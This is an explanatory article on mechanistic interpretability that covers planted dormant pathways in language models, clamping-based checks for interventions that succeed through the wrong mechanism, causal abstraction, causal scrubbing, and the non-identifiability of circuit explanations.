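In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which interventions succeed for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It ran 1,405,500 interventions on the models' residual streams. The tasks were subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

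A planted unit measures the activation along one direction and outputs zero up to a threshold set above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value is 2.0, the threshold might be 2.2. The unit then outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers to them don't change. If an intervention pushes the value to 2.7, the unit outputs 0.5. Liu and Chen scaled the effects so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation usually shifts the logit difference by about 3.

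The planted units form four kinds of pathway. In the first, they act directly on the output; in the second, they drive one existing neuron; and in the third, they drive 64 existing neurons. All three make individual units abnormally active. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural, as with the point (1, 1) in the circle example.

Researchers switched off the planted pathway to test whether an intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason. If the predicted answer disappeared, the pathway had been necessary for it.

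### Distance is the wrong thing to measure

A patched activation that lies far from all natural ones would be an obvious warning sign that the intervention may have succeeded through a mechanism the network does not use. Liu and Chen tested how well this sign works using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success through the wrong mechanism looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

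The distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a surface fitted to nearby ones never scored above 0.62 on either task, and on the pronoun task both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. There, successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that small changes are enough to alter the answer through the planted pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needs larger ones. A test that Grant and colleagues had proposed, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural ones and checks whether the output changes, scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

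Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They recorded the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. The score is the amount by which clamping reduces the answer's lead, divided by the typical lead on natural prompts. If an intervention favours "she" by 4.0, clamping reduces this to 0.5, and the natural lead is 3.5, the score is (4.0 − 0.5) ÷ 3.5 = 1.

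The table gives AUROC scores among successful interventions. "Visible" refers to the three kinds of pathway in which individual units leave their natural range, and "in-range" refers to the fourth kind.

| Model and task | Distance from fitted surface, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
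| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

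The high scores for visible pathways follow partly from the definition of a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen defined it by switching the pathway off, and clamping a new unit that is always zero on natural prompts does nearly the same thing. They treat these results as a sanity check. The scores also depend on how they are averaged. When Liu and Chen pool the interventions from all GPT-2 pronoun experiments, clamping scores only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways.

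In-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping often fails it because limiting each neuron separately still allows unnatural combinations of activations. The last column shows a version that first moves each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This helps in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but not on the pronoun task in GPT-2 or Qwen. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an unsolved problem.

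### Optimisers find the shortcut

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the altered models to see which route it would find. On the pronoun task, visible planted pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of successes, depending on the model and kind of pathway. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, they did so in 0.2% to 7% of successes in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less often on the pronoun task, in 6% to 25% of successes.

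Even directions that DAS had learned before the planting were affected. When Liu and Chen applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, visible pathways dominated in 31% to 77% of the pronoun successes.

Liu and Chen then restricted DAS to directions where the genuine signal should be absent, by excluding the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. This restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples with visible pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore poor evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway exists. The experiment does not show how often such pathways exist, because Liu and Chen deliberately made theirs easy to use.

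### Models without planted pathways

For unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted how many successful interventions had a clamping score above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical natural lead. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. This count included the Mary sentences for all models except Pythia-1.4B.

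In GPT-2 and Pythia, this held even for the restricted search. When the search excluded only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had a score above 1. A likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, so success in the remaining space doesn't by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

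Qwen2.5-7B was the exception: when the restricted search changed the residual stream at the last position, some of its successes did depend on activity outside the natural ranges. This was true of 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns with one of the most variable directions excluded, and of 47 of 155 and 8 of 69 with four excluded. Full and mean-difference patches at the same place produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes. The neurons involved are also active on natural prompts, but the interventions drove them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot switch off the suspected route to check. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, which could make the dependence look greater than it is.

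The reassuring results are also limited by what the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. If GPT-2 or Pythia has natural in-range pathways, the check would almost certainly miss them. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss routes through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it examined only every second MLP layer.

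The check doesn't settle the dispute about GPT-2's MLP layer either. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues already expected fewer problems. In the MLP case, the dormant part lies inside the patched layer, and the name movers may process its output normally, so a test of later neurons might find nothing unusual.

### Checks for a successful patch

If patching one direction changes the answer, the easiest check is to patch the whole component too. If that doesn't change the answer, the direction is suspect, as in GPT-2's MLP layer, although interactions between parts of the component could produce the same pattern. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore gives further evidence, but this test isn't conclusive, as the toy network shows. The evidence that the network uses the direction is stronger if researchers also identify which components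 write to it and which ones use it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream.

Learned directions need many training examples and a test on new ones, preferably with different names and sentence templates. This prevents a direction from just inserting a memorised answer, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the MLP direction kept its effect on new sentences. Repeating the search with random weights in the patched layer shows how much the optimiser can achieve without any learned mechanism.

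Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations away from natural ones and repeating it in different contexts. They also added a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In an artificial classification task, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a light version of the penalty also reduced the distance while preserving accuracy. But the planted pathways show that an intervention can stay close to natural activations and still work through a mechanism the network does not use.

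Penalising unnatural activity in later layers addresses the problem more directly. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen found that this penalty cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search was restricted to a subspace, however, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. They advise against trusting a success in a restricted subspace even with the penalty.

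## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

A successful patch shows that changing an activation changes the network's answer, but several explanations of what the network computes may predict the same change. If they all pass every test, the experiments give no reason to prefer one of them.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding when a simple algorithm explains a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory and show that activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and circuit analysis all fit into it. The researcher first chooses an alignment, which links each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network. The algorithm explains the network under that alignment if matching interventions on both always give matching results:

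τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here, i is a change to the network's activations, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm's variables, and τ maps the network's state to values of those variables.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, with some component holding the intermediate sum S = a + b. An interchange intervention tests this by patching, with a prediction worked out in advance:

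1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (5, 4, 2).
2. In the algorithm, replace the base value S = 3 with the source value S = 9. The predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base input, but copy in the component's activation from the source input. The hypothesis passes if the output is 12.

Suppose four networks all add correctly but differ in what the component holds. The rest of each network adds whatever is missing.

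| What the component holds | Output after the patch | Share of matches over all input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 100% |
| a | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 10% |
| b + c | 1 + 6 = 7 | 6.7% |
| a + b + c | 11 | 10% |

The last column gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched outputs that match the algorithm's, assuming that every number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Wrong hypotheses score above zero because some of their predictions are correct by coincidence. For example, a component that holds only *a* passes whenever *b* is the same in both inputs. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy, and all four networks would score 100%.

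*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small on this task and compared, layer by layer, the hypotheses that the model first adds a and b, a and c, or b and c. The paper points out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since anyone can add useless steps to a correct one. Only interventions can distinguish such algorithms, and researchers can rarely try every intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a small handcrafted network with 81 possible inputs, for which a complete check includes 81³ = 531,441 ways of swapping two variables at once. For larger networks, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

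### Swaps that should change nothing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a related test that predicts no change, in which researchers replace activations in every way that should leave the behaviour the same if the hypothesis is true. In the sum, the component supposedly holds a + b = 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), so replacing its activation with the one from (2, 1, 7), where a + b is also 3, should leave the output at 6. If the component holds only a, the output changes to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

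Parts of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The method makes all these replacements in the same run, working back from the output, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the replacements.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis covered what each of three heads computes. It recovered 88% of the performance when it also included where two of the heads get their information, 84% when it included this for only the third head, and 72% when it included this for all three. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail, which means that judging by the score alone favours vague hypotheses.

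The standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, in which the heads match only the current token, recovered 35%. The score rose to 86% after several revisions, one of which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

A false or incomplete hypothesis can still score well. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, a hypothesis that mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other gets the same score as the correct one. Omissions can also cancel out. Suppose a model's logit difference of 3 consists of 3 from a main mechanism, 1 from a second helpful part and −1 from a part that works against the answer. If scrubbing removes the last two contributions, the logit difference is still 3, so the hypothesis seems complete even though it omits two parts.

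Scrubbing can also reduce harmful noise. If two noise terms each have a variance of 1 and are perfectly correlated, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from separate inputs makes them independent and lowers the variance of the sum to 2. A hypothesis that ignores the correlation may therefore score better than one that includes it. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that changes the score most, which should expose such omissions.

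One of the method's developers later wrote that its main contribution was negative, showing how incomplete existing explanations were, and that the group stopped working on interpretability a few months later. Another researcher replied that explanations had held up well in some small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

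They began with the usual order of circuit analysis, finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They tested every possible subnetwork by deleting everything else, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several readings because its activation may take more than two values. Suppose it equals 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. A reading is consistent if the values of the gates in one layer always determine those in the next. If other neurons supply both OR and AND, either reading of this neuron is consistent. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore result from describing a three-valued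 neuron with only two values. Describing it as a count of the inputs that equal 1 would cover both readings.

Researchers can also work in the opposite order, choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Many algorithms can compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidates and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each candidate. Even the strictest form of the test therefore could not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it is implemented.

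They repeated the experiment with other gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search left out the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

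The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one extra harmless connection counts as a separate circuit. They are also specific to networks trained on very few tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model has far more tasks but also far more neurons, so these results are not a basis for predicting how many explanations it would allow.

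Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which they see as a sign that the problem persists at larger scale. But they could search only the final part of the network, whose hidden layers also have three neurons, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) offers some evidence from larger models on whether separate parts of a set of neurons can each do the job of the whole set. It found that they often can when a model is unsure of its answer, and less often when it is confident.

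### When the map does the computing

Researchers rarely expect a variable to occupy its own neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for it along learned directions, after rotating the activation space. The rotation is one example of an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation h in new coordinates. An interchange intervention then becomes

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

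Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, with a perfect IIA. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
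3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

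The sum example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Each activation comes from only one input, so φ can identify that input, write a + b in one coordinate and store the input in the others. For (1, 2, 3), the first coordinate is 3. Changing it to 9 gives a combination that no natural input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation for which the network outputs 12. The intervention therefore succeeds even if no part of the network adds a and b, because φ does the addition.

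Even if suitable maps exist, training on a limited number of examples may not find them. Sutter and colleagues tested this first on networks that decide whether two pairs of objects match, in that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are easiest to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer appeared to be located in particular layers. On networks with random weights, IIA still exceeded 80% with the most complex maps. But for one candidate algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing anything, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the maps still being too small.

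They then turned to the Mary sentences, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

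The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

### What could narrow the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does in a study of how Llama handles cyclic concepts. This prevents the lookup used in the proof, and in Pythia the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps can also supply part of the answer. They also miss anything that the model represents non-linearly. More than one explanation can still pass under this restriction. All 159 alignments for XOR satisfy it, because they link variables directly to neurons, without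 even a rotation.

Researchers can also require an explanation to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised information about particular names. The same kind of map had done almost perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs need to be new in a relevant way. This requirement does little to narrow down the 85 XOR circuits, because XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, and every circuit gives the right answer to all four.

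An explanation can also be wrong about the inputs it was tested on. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that are always equal. If the output depends only on the first, an algorithm that uses only the second can still pass as a valid abstraction. An input where the two differ, such as (0, 1), would reveal the mistake. A commenter suggested adding to the explanation the condition that the inputs are equal. The author replied that the explanation would then predict correctly but still misidentify the cause.

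Preferring simpler explanations helps researchers compare maps. The map needed for a nearly perfect IIA became simpler as Pythia learned the task, so an IIA score is more informative if researchers also report the map's complexity and the score for an untrained copy of the model. However, nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never resolved it. Preferring simpler explanations also did not narrow the explanations for XOR to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

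More varied interventions can eliminate some rival explanations. When pathways A and B are each sufficient for a behaviour, as in an OR gate, a circuit containing either one alone is perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation identifiable. If only A mattered, ablating A in the full network would stop the behaviour, but B keeps it going. Ablating B rules out the circuit with B alone in the same way, which leaves the explanation that either pathway is enough. This approach does not help with the XOR alignments, which had already passed every interchange intervention on their variables.

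Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. All the XOR network's perfect circuits predict its output equally well. The choice between circuits can still matter for control, because someone who wants to disable a behaviour may delete one sufficient circuit and find that another still produces it. It is therefore reasonable to accept several explanations for the predictions and interventions that researchers have tested, but those explanations may not work equally well for others.

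Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how networks encode information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition that must be combined with other criteria.

### Three kinds of causal claim

Whether it is a problem that several explanations pass the same tests depends on what a researcher claims. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of claims from Judea Pearl's work on causality, in which each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

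| Claim | Example | Methods that usually support it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | An activation predicts whether the model will refuse | Probes, sparse autoencoders, automatic feature labels |
| Average effect of an intervention | Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, over the tested prompts | Ablation, activation patching, circuit discovery |
| What would have happened on this input | The model complied with this request, but would have refused it if the activation had been different | A matching intervention on that same prompt |

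Ablation and patching studies usually support the middle claim. They show how a particular replacement changes a particular measure, on average, over a set of prompts. Circuit studies support the same kind of claim about a group of components. Joshi and colleagues object when researchers go on to call the group "the" mechanism. Even if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, another circuit might pass the same test. The XOR experiments examine this possibility.

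An average effect also doesn't determine the effect on any one input. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1 on average, it may lower it by 1 on every prompt, or by 2 on half of them and not at all on the rest. Most heads in the circuit for the Mary sentences vary at least this much.

In the simplest cases, researchers can test a claim about a single input directly. They can run a network twice on one prompt, change a single activation in the second run, and see the effect of that change. A doctor cannot make the same comparison, because one patient cannot both take and not take a drug at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single inputs largely unverifiable without controlled data, which is too pessimistic for these cases.

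Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", are hard to test because a researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. Several changes might produce a refusal, and one of them might do so without representing harm. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend stating which explanations researchers cannot tell apart with the available interventions. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same to anyone without a magnet.
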